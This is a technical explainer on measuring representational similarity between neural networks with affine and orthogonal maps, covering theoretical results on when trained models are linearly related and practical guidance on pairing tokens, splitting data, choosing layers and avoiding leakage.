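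The best reply is that an exact affine map carries over everything that is linear. If a source activation is a sum of feature directions dᵢ with coefficients cᵢ, then

W(c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …) = c₁Wd₁ + c₂Wd₂ + …

Each feature reappears in the target with the same coefficient, along the direction Wdᵢ, unless Wdᵢ = 0. If a feature is anything a linear classifier can read, two models with exact maps in both directions therefore share all their features. But f + g is then as much a feature as f, so we cannot use this definition to distinguish the two models in the example. Real maps are also inexact, and the features they lose may be important.

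*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves a version of the reply. Under certain assumptions, the linear approximation error between two networks' representations, measured in both directions, limits how far apart their mechanistic interpretations can be. Such a theorem needs assumptions because, in the f and g example, the error is zero in both directions, yet an interpretation that includes the next layer would have to differ. The paper also notes that a linear measure may describe representations on complicated curved surfaces poorly.

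A model can also represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) finds that, because of this, two systems that share only some features can have a higher CKA score than two with identical features, if the second pair represents its features in fewer dimensions.

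The same reversal occurs with affine maps. Suppose both models have the same 1,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance, but the source compresses them into 200 random directions. A linear map can then recover only about a fifth of the variance, so R² is about 0.2. If the source instead gives each of its 1,000 features a separate dimension but has only half of the target's features, R² is about 0.5. The models that share only half their features therefore get the higher score.

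### A source can contain the target without corresponding to it

An affine map can ignore source directions, so a source that retains enough information can predict almost any target. For example, a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step computes W₂W₁x from the input x. If its hidden layer W₁x preserves the whole input, a linear map can recover x, and another can then compute the hidden layer of any other linear network from x, whatever task that network performs.

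In networks of this kind, many choices of W₁ and W₂ give the same function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) took random walks through the choices that solve a task optimally and measured R² between the hidden layers along the way. R² was only slightly higher on average when two networks computed the same function than when they computed different ones. It depended mainly on whether the source's hidden layer also carried parts of the input that the task did not require. Hidden layers that carried only what the task required predicted richer ones poorly, even when both networks computed the same function.

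Nonlinear networks can also have different hidden activations but classify images the same way. Braun and colleagues trained one to classify handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

A low score can mislead for the same reason. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising their similarity to it. If the penalty is based on how well the reference predicts the new network, the new network can keep a version of the reference solution in a few dimensions and fill the others with irrelevant activity, which drives R² towards zero. The paper's penalty is therefore based on how well the new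 network predicts the reference.

Braun and colleagues also explain why trained networks might not use all this freedom. If small random errors affect the weights, and the errors are scaled suitably for the two layers, the expected loss grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Here the inputs are the columns of X. The solutions most robust to such errors have small hidden activations and small readout weights. For a given task, these solutions have the same hidden activations up to a rotation. If training favours these solutions, two networks that learn the same function should match well under Procrustes.

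This is a serious reply, but it depends on how training works. Robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden layer in a way that robustness to input noise and good performance on new data do not. The proof covers only linear networks with one hidden layer, although experiments on digit classifiers agreed with it. For example, adding idle neurons to a trained network left its function unchanged but made its accuracy fall faster when the weights were noisy.

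### A flexible map favours the directions that agree

Shang and colleagues tested how the choice of map affects a similarity score by generating pairs of whitened 64-dimensional representations whose correlation they set in advance. They fitted each map on 50,000 points and computed the average cosine between displacements drawn from 10,000 other points.

| Preset correlation | Rotation | Rotation, then a factor per dimension | Full linear map |
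|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.3 | 0.295 | 0.361 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.7 | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.748 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |

Averaged over the nine preset values from 0.1 to 0.9, the rotation undershot by 0.004, the full linear map overshot by 0.063, and the rotation with a separate factor for each dimension overshot by 0.038.

The overshoot comes from how the full map weights directions, not from overfitting. The map has only 64 weights per target dimension, fitted on 50,000 points, and overfitting would lower the score on new points. More data would therefore not remove the overshoot.

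Between whitened spaces, as shown earlier, the two maps differ only in the factor wᵢ for each canonical direction, which is 1 for the rotation and the canonical correlation ρᵢ for the full map. When the number of dimensions d is large, the typical cosine between mapped and target displacements is close to

(w₁ρ₁ + … + w_dρ_d) / √(d(w₁² + … + w_d²))

The cosine is the mean of the correlations ρᵢ for the rotation, and the square root of the mean of ρᵢ² for the full map. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the rotation would score 0.60 and the full map 0.67. The full map scores higher because it shrinks the directions with low correlation, so they count for less in the cosine.

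If all the ρᵢ were equal, the two maps would score the same, so the correlations in the test must have varied between directions. At a preset value of 0.5, the scores in the table imply a standard deviation of about 0.32.

The affine map's R² is still an accurate estimate of how much variance a linear map can predict. For the preset value of 0.5, it would be about 0.588², or 0.35, on whitened data. But it would be a mistake to interpret the cosine of 0.588 as the average agreement between the two spaces. Favouring the directions that agree can also help with retrieval, where *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* finds that methods that maximise agreement, such as canonical correlation analysis, typically beat a strict rotation.

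### Wide layers and the layer-matching test

With few inputs, a flexible comparison can give every source the same score. Kornblith and colleagues prove this for any score that stays the same when we multiply the source by an invertible matrix. Suppose two sources, X and Z, each have at least as many units as there are inputs, with linearly independent rows. We can add rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same with Z to make Z′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Z′ is then invertible and satisfies XA = Z. Since the score is the same for X and XA, it must also be the same for X and Z, even if one source is trained and the other is untrained.

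They also trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was the corresponding one. With the output layer excluded, guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

| Score used for matching | Correct layer |
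|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| Affine R² | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, object that Kornblith and colleagues did not cross-validate the flexible measures, so overfitting could explain why those measures failed on wide layers. The size of the first layer supports this explanation. It has 16,384 units if every channel at every image position counts as one, so with the 50,000 training images, the formula from the previous section gives a training R² of about 0.33 even for unrelated layers.

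Results on transformers support it too. For these tests, Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units, and every measure did better than chance. Mean squared canonical correlation beat linear CKA at three of the four places they tested within each sublayer. Affine R² found the right sublayer 76–84% of the time at three of those places. It did much worse in the residual stream, as described earlier, and lack of data is unlikely to be the cause.

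The theorem therefore applies to scores on the fitted pairs, not to the linear ceiling or to a good held-out estimate of it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that width and depth can confound comparisons between models that use other similarity measures, and corrects for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly permuted pairings.

### When the best predictor is the wrong model

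Avitan and Golan show that cross-validation does not always make flexible comparisons reliable. They used 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a matrix that transformed the network's activations so that similarities between pictures predicted the human choices.

They then used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, with about as much randomness as the human ones, and refitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch. If accuracy on new pictures identifies the right representation, the network that generated the choices should have the highest accuracy. Random guessing would pick that network 5% of the time.

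| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the right network won |
|---|---|
| Thousands | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

The errors were systematic. A version of the image–text model CLIP often scored highest when another network had generated the data. Using only each network's 500 largest principal components, so that all had the same number of features, did not help. With ten more candidates, accuracy levelled off near 70%.

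Much of the confusion between networks seems to come from the fitted matrix. When the matrix had to change a network's geometry a lot to match human judgments, the resulting choices were easier to predict from other networks. Stricter maps made the right network easier to identify but predicted the human choices less well.

Avitan and Golan show that a model can predict held-out data better than the model that generated the data. Their percentages don't apply to predicting activations, because a single noisy choice among three pictures contains far less information than an activation vector. They caution that the problem could be more or less severe with neural recordings.

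Comparisons between networks and brains raise the same difficulty. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) used ridge regression to predict brain scans of ten people watching short videos from the activations of 47 vision models. For most brain regions, several models with different architectures and training methods did about equally well. The best models predicted a person's brain scans at least as well as another person's scans did. If prediction scores measured similarity, a video network would be at least as similar to a person's visual cortex as another person's visual cortex is. Noise explains part of this result, because brain scans are noisy predictors and network activations are not.

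Features in the visual cortex grow more complex from the early area V1 to higher areas, so a good model of V1 should not predict the higher areas equally well. Yet models from the V-JEPA 2 family, which had some of the highest scores, predicted V1 and the higher areas about equally well. This would be expected if the models contain many kinds of features without corresponding to any one region.

Höfling and colleagues compared each model's pattern of scores across regions with the pattern found between brains, mainly using correlations of distances instead of regression. No model reached the level of agreement found between brains. The researchers conclude that linear predictivity may be enough for choosing a useful predictor of brain activity, but that claims that models and brains compute in similar ways need stronger evidence.

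### The same information with an R² of zero

A low score is also inconclusive. Suppose the source has three units, a, b and c, each +1 or −1, with all eight combinations equally likely. The target also has three units, with the values ab, bc and abc. Every target unit is uncorrelated with every source unit. For example, the product of ab and a is b, which averages zero. The best affine map therefore always predicts the mean and has an R² of 0.

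Yet the two sets of activations contain exactly the same information. Multiplying bc by abc gives a, multiplying ab by abc gives c, and multiplying all three gives b. Linear prediction of the source units from the target units also has an R² of 0, because each source unit is a product of at least two target units. A small nonlinear network could learn either conversion perfectly.

Whether these two models share features again depends on the definition. The value of a is easy to read from the source, while whether a and b agree is easy to read from the target. A linear classifier trained to detect a would work perfectly on the source and no better than chance on the target.

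Trained models may also contain nonlinear relations that a rotation misses. Shang and colleagues divided each model's whitened representation into directions that agree across models and directions that don't. The two parts had little linear dependence on each other, which whitening largely guarantees, but they had substantially more dependence under a measure sensitive to nonlinear relations. This dependence is within each model, so it does not show that one model's unshared directions can be predicted from another model. Fitting a nonlinear map between the models could test that, but as Lenc and Vedaldi pointed out, a flexible enough map can succeed whatever the two models have learned.

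## Reasons to expect a linear relation between trained models

A high affine score can come from a few high-variance directions, from the input both models share, or from source activations that contain more information than the source model needs. But there are also theoretical reasons to expect that what models learn in training makes them linearly related. One argument applies to models that give the same outputs, and another to models that represent the same features.

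### Models with the same outputs

A language model converts its final activation x into next-token probabilities with a linear output layer. Each token t has an output vector gₜ, and its logit is the dot product gₜ · x. The token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Many image classifiers work the same way, with classes instead of tokens. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two such models have the same width, meet one further condition, and give the same probabilities for every input, then one model's final activations equal the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix.

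The proof is short. Let the target have final activation y and output vectors hₜ. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is the difference between their scores, because the normalising constant cancels. Equal probabilities therefore mean that

(g_a − g_b) · x = (h_a − h_b) · y

If the activations have d dimensions, we choose d pairs of tokens and stack the difference vectors as the rows of two d × d matrices, A for the source and B for the target. Then Ax = By, and if B has an inverse,

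y = B⁻¹Ax

The matrix B⁻¹A is the same for every input, so the linear ceiling between the two final layers is 1.

The further condition, called diversity, is that some choice of d pairs makes both A and B invertible. This requires at least d + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer has too few classes, and its outputs constrain at most nine directions of that layer.

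*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) extends the result to output layers that also add a constant to each token's score. The relation between the final activations is then affine.

The theorem supports the affine map but gives no reason to expect a rotation, since it allows any invertible matrix. It also does not determine which directions the models use as features. In the earlier example, the source held f and g in separate units and the target held f + g and f − g, yet with suitable output vectors the two models give identical probabilities.

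In a transformer, x is the vector after the last normalisation, which discards the length of the residual-stream vector. So before that step, two models with the same outputs need to match only up to a scale factor that can differ between inputs.

Roeder and colleagues also tested whether trained models come close to the theoretical result. In networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs, linear similarity between separately trained copies increased with training time, the amount of data and the size of the network. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, keeping the same number of principal components from each. The correlation between models was stronger at the final layer than at the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theorem, although the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models. Models of different widths cannot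 both meet the diversity condition and give identical outputs, because the wider model's scores vary in more directions.

### When the outputs only nearly agree

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the practical question is how much alignment near-agreement guarantees. Lee and Kondor give a simple bound. Let G and H be the two output matrices, with one row per token, and let ε² be the mean squared distance between the score vectors Gx and Hy. Let σ be the smallest singular value of H, so that H never shortens a vector by more than the factor σ. If H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H, the linear map H⁺G predicts y with a mean squared error of at most ε²/σ². In terms of R²,

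linear ceiling ≥ 1 − ε² / (σ² tr(Σyy))

The bound is weak when the output layer gives some direction little weight. Suppose the target has two uncorrelated dimensions of variance 1, and its output layer multiplies one by 10 and the other by 0.1. If ε² is 0.01, the squared error is at most 0.0001 in the first dimension but can reach 1 in the second, all of that dimension's variance. The two models may then share nothing in the second dimension, and the guaranteed ceiling is only 0.5.

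Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's true probability and the probability the model gives it. This doesn't directly make two models' scores agree. Unlikely outcomes have little weight in the average. Suppose two classifiers both give "cat" a probability of about 0.9999 for a picture of a cat. One gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "lorry" 10⁻⁸, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0009, but their scores for "dog" and "lorry" each differ by 9.2.

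In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to construct pairs of models that are arbitrarily close in KL divergence but far from linearly related. Each model places an input's activation near the output vector of the input's most likely label, but the two models arrange the labels differently, so neighbouring labels in one are far apart in the other. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident without moving the activations. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

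They also found rearranged labels in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final layers. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so this pair shows that equally good models can differ, but it doesn't show that models with nearly the same outputs can. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes their arrangement unusually important.

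Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose comparing the scores directly. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they first shift each input's scores to average zero. Let δ² be the mean squared distance between the two models' shifted score vectors. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − δ² / (dμ)

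where d is the width of the final layer. The scores of a d-dimensional model vary in only d directions, and μ is the variance along the weakest of them. It is small if the final activation hardly varies in some direction or if the output layer hardly reads it.

For a model with 1,000 dimensions, 50,000 tokens and μ = 1, guaranteeing a mean correlation of 0.9 requires δ² to be at most 100. This allows a typical difference of about 0.045 in each token's score. If μ is 0.01, the typical difference must be ten times smaller.

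A small KL divergence guarantees a small δ² only if both models give every token at least some minimum probability τ. In that case,

δ² ≤ (4(ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is too weak to be useful in practice. Language models may still do better than the worst case, because a token that is very unlikely in one context is often plausible in another, and training constrains its output vector there.

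They tested the two distances by distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, students trained to minimise KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with their teachers. Students trained to match the scores reached about 0.77, with almost the same classification accuracy. On a set of bird pictures, the teacher's final layer encoded an attribute such as crest colour. A linear classifier could hardly recover this attribute from the KL-trained students. On students trained to minimise the absolute difference in scores, its accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher.

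This doesn't entirely isolate the effect of the distance, because scores may simply be easier to learn from. On the bird pictures and a synthetic dataset, students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than students trained to minimise it.

### How far the argument reaches into earlier layers

Similar outputs can be enough to make two models' final layers linearly related, so a high score there is weak evidence that the models compute their outputs in the same way. A high score at a middle layer would be more informative, but these theorems don't predict one. Lee and Kondor suggest that the relation between middle layers may be only approximately affine or take another form. Extending their proof would require showing how the later layers constrain the earlier ones.

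*Contravariance Theory* does this for a restricted class of networks. The argument uses the bends that units such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, put into a function. For example, suppose a layer of two ReLU units receives a number s, and the next layer computes

2 max(0, s − 1) + max(0, s − 3)

The slope changes at s = 1 and s = 3. Any other pair of ReLU units that produces this function must have one unit that switches at 1 and one at 3, because the slope can change only where a unit switches. The two layers therefore have the same units, apart from order and scale. The units must still match if the next layers agree only up to an invertible affine map, because such a map cannot remove a bend.

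The paper repeats this step backwards from the last layer. It proves that if two networks of equal depth have affinely related last layers, their individual units match at every earlier layer. The units must be ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The proof also needs two conditions:

1. Each layer is minimal, which means roughly that none of its units duplicates what the others compute.
2. The weights do not belong to an exceptional set that has probability zero if one draws weights at random from a continuous distribution.

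Neither condition is certain to hold after training, because training does not draw weights at random and large networks may have redundant units. *Contravariance Theory* argues that many layers are narrow relative to their tasks and that larger models keep improving, which suggests that they use most of their capacity, but it leaves testing this to future work. Nonlinear units are also essential. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, many different hidden layers could compute the same function.

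A version of the theorem for approximate agreement also requires each layer to be well conditioned. An error at one layer may correspond to an error up to L times larger at the layer before, and these factors multiply across layers. If L is 2 at every step, an error at the last layer could correspond to one about a thousand times larger ten layers earlier. The paper doesn't estimate L for real networks, so the number of layers the guarantee covers is still unknown.

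Some evidence fits the proposed mechanism. When researchers trained copies of an AlexNet-like image classifier from different starting points, corresponding layers were close to linearly related before each nonlinear step but much less so after it. The next layer's weights then restored the near-linear relation. According to the theory, this happens because later weights suppress activity specific to one copy.

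For transformers, *Contravariance Theory* predicts that two models should have matching units inside their MLP blocks, the layers of ordinary units that write to the residual stream, but that their residual streams should match only up to an affine map. If the theory's conditions hold, this is a reason to expect the best linear map between the middle layers of two language models to predict well, but not a reason to expect that map to be a rotation.

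### Models with the same features

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) derive an affine map without assuming anything about the outputs. They hypothesize that when two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map relates the activations at some layer of one model to those at some layer of the other.

They assume a universal set of features, each with a vector wᵢ in a space of D dimensions, where D is larger than the width of either model. An input activates a few features with strengths cᵢ, which gives the universal vector z = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …. Each model then compresses z into its own space with a matrix and adds a constant:

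x = P_x z + b_x and y = P_y z + b_y

The proposed map from source to target multiplies the source activation by W = P_y P_x⁺, where P_x⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P_x, and adds a constant shift. It reconstructs the universal vector from the source activation, then compresses it as the target model does.

The strongest assumption is that both models activate the same features with the same strengths on every input, since both equations contain the same z. Bello and colleagues choose layers at similar relative depths to make this more plausible. If a feature is always twice as strong in the target, an affine map can rescale it, provided the source gives it a separate direction. But no affine map can correct for a ratio that changes from input to input.

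The derivation also assumes that the source keeps everything about z that the target keeps, which Bello and colleagues do not state. Without this assumption the affine map is not exact, because P_x compresses D dimensions into fewer and the pseudo-inverse can recover only the part of z that the source keeps. Suppose the universal space has three uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, and the source keeps the first two while the target keeps the last two. The affine map can then predict only one of the target's two dimensions, for an R² of 0.5, even though the features and their strengths are identical in both models. If z is a combination of only a few features at a time, a nonlinear method might recover more of it, and the linear ceiling would then understate what the models share.

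### The check on decoder matrices

As evidence, Bello and colleagues show that steering vectors still work after the map is used to transfer them to another model. They also compare the models' features directly, using sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma 2 models from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024).

They took the decoders for layer 20 of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models. Each decoder has 16,384 features as rows, so the matrices are 16,384 × 2,304 and 16,384 × 3,584. They used least squares to predict the smaller model's matrix from the larger one's. The error matrix had a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 114. They call this small relative to the number of entries and interpret it as strong evidence that the two sets of features are close to linearly related.

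The error is hard to interpret without knowing the norm of the target matrix. Lieberum and colleagues kept every feature vector at length one throughout training. If the released vectors also have length one, the target matrix has a squared norm of 16,384 and a norm of 128, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 128.

Even unrelated features would do better than that, because of the overfitting described earlier. With 3,584 source columns and 16,384 rows, least squares fits on average 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of an unrelated target's squared length. The remaining error is

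√(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113

The reported 114 is almost exactly what chance would produce. The error per entry is about 0.019, nearly as large as a typical entry of the target matrix, which is about 0.021.

Bello and colleagues compared their result with random matrices of the same dimensions and found much larger errors, but they do not give the scale of those matrices. If the entries came from a standard normal distribution, the target's norm would be about 6,144 and the error about 5,430, simply because the entries are larger. Random rows of length one would be a fair baseline and would give an error of about 113.

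Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the autoencoders after training so that users would not have to normalise the activations. This rescaling could have changed the lengths of the feature vectors. If so, both 128 and 113 would change by the same factor, but the close match between 114 and the chance value would be a coincidence.

The result isn't evidence against the hypothesis either. The comparison assumes that row i of both decoders represents the same feature, but separately trained autoencoders list their features in unrelated orders, so the result would probably be at chance level even if the models shared every feature. A better test would first pair features that activate similarly on the same text, then fit the matrix on some pairs and measure the error on others.

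### Shared attributes with different strengths

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, drop the assumption of equal strengths. In their statistical model, an input has a small set of attributes, which are the same whichever network processes it. Each network has its own direction for every attribute and its own strength for every attribute of every input, and it adds some noise:

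activation = sum of (strength × direction) over the input's attributes + noise

If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the strengths stay within fixed limits, and the noise is small, the dot product between two activations depends mainly on the attributes that the inputs share. Bangachev and colleagues prove that inputs that share enough attributes have similar activations in any network that meets these conditions, and that inputs with sufficiently similar activations must share attributes. Two networks can therefore largely agree on which inputs are close neighbours even if their larger-scale geometry differs.

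This is weaker than predicting a near-perfect affine map. For example, a rare attribute might be present on the same inputs in both networks, but with a strength of 1 or 3, chosen independently in each network with equal probability. An affine map would then predict only about 64% of the attribute's variance in the target. A nonlinear map that detects whether the attribute is present could predict about 80%, the most any map could. Linear prediction can therefore understate how many attributes two models share.

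Bangachev and colleagues tested parts of this account on language, vision and text-embedding models. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model and found that the sparse codes often agreed better across models than the original activations. Subtracting the mean activation and normalising the lengths also consistently improved agreement. They measured agreement mainly by counting the nearest neighbours two models share, so these results support the predictions about neighbourhoods more directly than they support the existence of an accurate linear map.

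They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree better on common words than on rare ones. The difference was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, just as the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples. Common words make up most of ordinary text, so an R² measured on such text may mainly reflect the inputs that both models have learned best.

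## Collecting pairs and fitting the maps

Because R² depends on the inputs, the first step is to choose texts similar to those the map will be used on. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge maps between language models on questions from nine domains. A map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new questions from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine scored 0.47, so covering more domains barely lowered R². When they left one domain out of the fit, the map scored −0.62 on that domain.

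### Tokens, prompts or averages

The next choice is what each row of X and Y represents. Pairing activations by token position gives the most pairs, and it is usually necessary for feeding mapped activations into the target model, because that model keeps a separate vector for each token. Averaging over a sentence or document gives only one pair per text, but it removes the need to match tokens between the two models.

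R² on individual tokens is not comparable to R² on averages over a text's tokens. Suppose each target vector is the sum of a part shared by the whole text, with variance 1, and a part specific to the token, with variance 9 and independent from token to token. A map that perfectly predicts only the shared part has an R² of 0.1 on tokens. Averaging 20 tokens from the same text cuts the specific part's variance to 9/20 = 0.45, so the same map has an R² of 1/1.45 = 0.69 on averages.

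A third option is to use the activation at a single position in each text, but some positions are bad choices. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared several positions in four small transformers and Mamba, a model that carries earlier text forward in a fixed-size state. In three of the transformers, the first token had the largest activation in every text. This is typical of an attention sink, a position that gets much of the attention by default. In these models, each position depends only on the text up to that point, so the first token's activation contains no information about the rest. Gabriel and colleagues settled on averages, although for Mamba the last token separated the categories of text better. Armstrong and colleagues use the last token of each prompt because only that position can reflect the whole prompt.

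### Matching tokens from different tokenizers

If two models have different tokenizers, their token positions don't line up. Suppose they split "He left unhappily in 1989" as follows.

| Text | Target's tokens | Source's tokens | Pairs from growing windows | Pairs from character offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | He | He | He + He | He + He |
| left | left | left | left + left | left + left |
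| unhappily | unhapp, ily | un, happily | ily + happily | unhapp + happily, ily + happily |
| in | in | in | in + in | in + in |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198, 9 | 1989 + 9 | 1989 + 9 |

The growing-window method comes from *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026). It starts with a window containing the next token from each model. If the windows' texts differ, it adds tokens to whichever window is shorter until the texts match. Here "un" is shorter than "unhapp", so the source's window grows to "unhappily", and then the target's window grows to match. The method keeps only the last token of each window, because only that token's activation can reflect the window's whole text.

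The alternative is to compare where tokens end in the original string. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each target token with the source token that ends at the same character or, if there is none, the next one to end. The target's "unhapp" ends at character 14, while the source's tokens end at characters 10 and 17, so its partner is "happily". That source vector reflects three letters that come after the target token ends. It also appears in two pairs with different targets, and no map can fit both. Keeping only tokens that end at exactly the same character avoids both problems and leaves the same five pairs as the growing windows.

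Growing windows rarely fail on ordinary text. Jiralerspong and Bricken aligned 992 of 1,000 texts between a Llama and a Qwen model. Ognev and colleagues extended the method to four tokenizers at once, ignoring differences in case and spacing, and 93% of their four million windows had only one token per model. Alignment broke off in nine of about 11,500 passages. Seven of these contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, in which some tokens hold only part of a character. The other two contained 17-digit identifiers that some tokenizers split into single digits, exceeding the limit of 16 tokens per window. Ognev and colleagues also store each pair's character position so they can add another model later without changing existing pairs.

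The method keeps only positions where a token ends in both models, so the matched positions are not a random sample. Even at these positions, the models may have different next tokens to predict. After "in", for example, the target's next token is "1989" and the source's is "198". This could lower the score in late layers, which prepare that prediction.

### Splitting by document

The pairs then need to be split into a training set for fitting the maps, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. All positions from one document should go into the same set.

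If the training and test sets share documents, information about those documents leaks from training to test. Suppose 30% of the target's variance comes from a vector that stays constant within each document, and the source has its own constant vector for each document, unrelated to the target's. With 1,000 documents and 2,048 source dimensions, some matrix almost certainly sends each document's source vector exactly to its target vector. A map fitted on half the positions of every document could then gain up to 0.3 in R² on the other half just by matching documents, but it would gain nothing on new documents. The earlier example of two models with random token vectors has the same problem, with repeated tokens instead of repeated documents.

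Separate documents can also be too similar to divide between the training and test sets. Copies of one web page should stay in the same set, and so should closely related words if each pair represents a word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* does not divide words with the same stem between the two sets. When fitting maps to image classifiers, it also removes training categories that are close in meaning to the test categories.

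### Choosing the layers

The simplest rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. If the source has L layers and the target has M, it pairs source layer i with the target layer j for which j/M is closest to i/L. For example, Ognev and colleagues compared models at half depth, using layer 14 of Qwen3, layer 8 of Llama and layer 13 of Gemma. Fixing the depth in advance prevents scores from influencing the choice. Armstrong and colleagues fixed it at one half but moved one model to three quarters because its own refusal direction (a vector that, when added to its activations, makes it refuse requests) had no effect at half depth. They made this change without regard to how well any map fitted.

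*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of text layer and video layer in five models that place both kinds of input in a shared space. The best combination for finding videos from text was usually at matched depth, but in one model, pairing the final text layer with the second-to-last video layer raised the retrieval score by 0.07 over the best matched pair.

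A sweep over all layer pairs finds such cases, but the best pair's score tends to be too high. Suppose 16 layer pairs are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will then exceed the true value by about 0.018 on average. With 448 candidates, from 16 source layers and 28 target layers, the expected excess rises to about 0.03. In practice the excess is smaller because all the candidates share the same held-out texts, which makes their errors correlated. To avoid this bias, we choose the layers on the validation pairs and score only the chosen layers on the test pairs.

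*Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) reports the highest ridge R² among 16 layer combinations for each of 20 model pairs, and all 20 values are above 0.62. Even if a separate test set confirmed these values, they would describe the best-matched layers, not typical ones.

### Preprocessing on training pairs only

Means, scale factors, principal components and whitening matrices should be estimated from the training pairs and applied unchanged to the held-out pairs. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compute the means on the 80% of pairs used for fitting and subtract them from the remaining 20%. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does the same with training and test words. Centring the test pairs on their own means would hide any error in the map's constant shift, and that error can be large when the test texts come from a new domain.

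Gabriel and colleagues measured the effect of a leak at this step. They reduced each model's activations by principal component analysis, fitted rotations, and checked how often a mapped text's nearest neighbour was its true partner. Their first version computed the components from all the texts, including the held-out ones, which inflated accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. The held-out texts helped determine which directions to keep, so those directions preserved more of the differences between the held-out texts. This leak is easy to miss because computing the components doesn't involve the pairing.

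Whitening can produce a misleading fit when there are few pairs. If there are no more pairs than dimensions, whitening typically puts all training points the same distance apart in both models, so a rotation fits the training pairs perfectly even if the models are unrelated. We can avoid this by reducing the dimension first or by adding a small constant to every variance before whitening.

Dividing each activation by its own length uses no estimates from other inputs, so it cannot leak information between the training and test data. But it changes the task, because the map no longer has to predict the target vector's length.

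### How many pairs each map needs

At width 2,048, an affine map has 2,048² weights and 2,048 constants, or 4,196,352 free parameters. A rotation has about half as many in its matrix. Its first column must have length one, which leaves 2,047 free choices. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves 2,046, and so on:

2,047 + 2,046 + … + 1 + 0 = 2,048 × 2,047 / 2 = 2,096,128

Both maps have a unique solution only with at least 2,049 pairs, one of which is needed to estimate the means. Although each pair supplies 2,048 target values, 1,024 pairs are not enough for a rotation, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the earlier pairs partly determine each new pair's target values.

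The maps differ more in how they respond to noise. An unpenalised affine map fitted on just over 2,049 pairs can produce huge errors on new inputs, as the overfitting formula shows. A rotation avoids this because its output vector always has the same length as its input. For both maps, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of tokens because positions in the same document are not independent.

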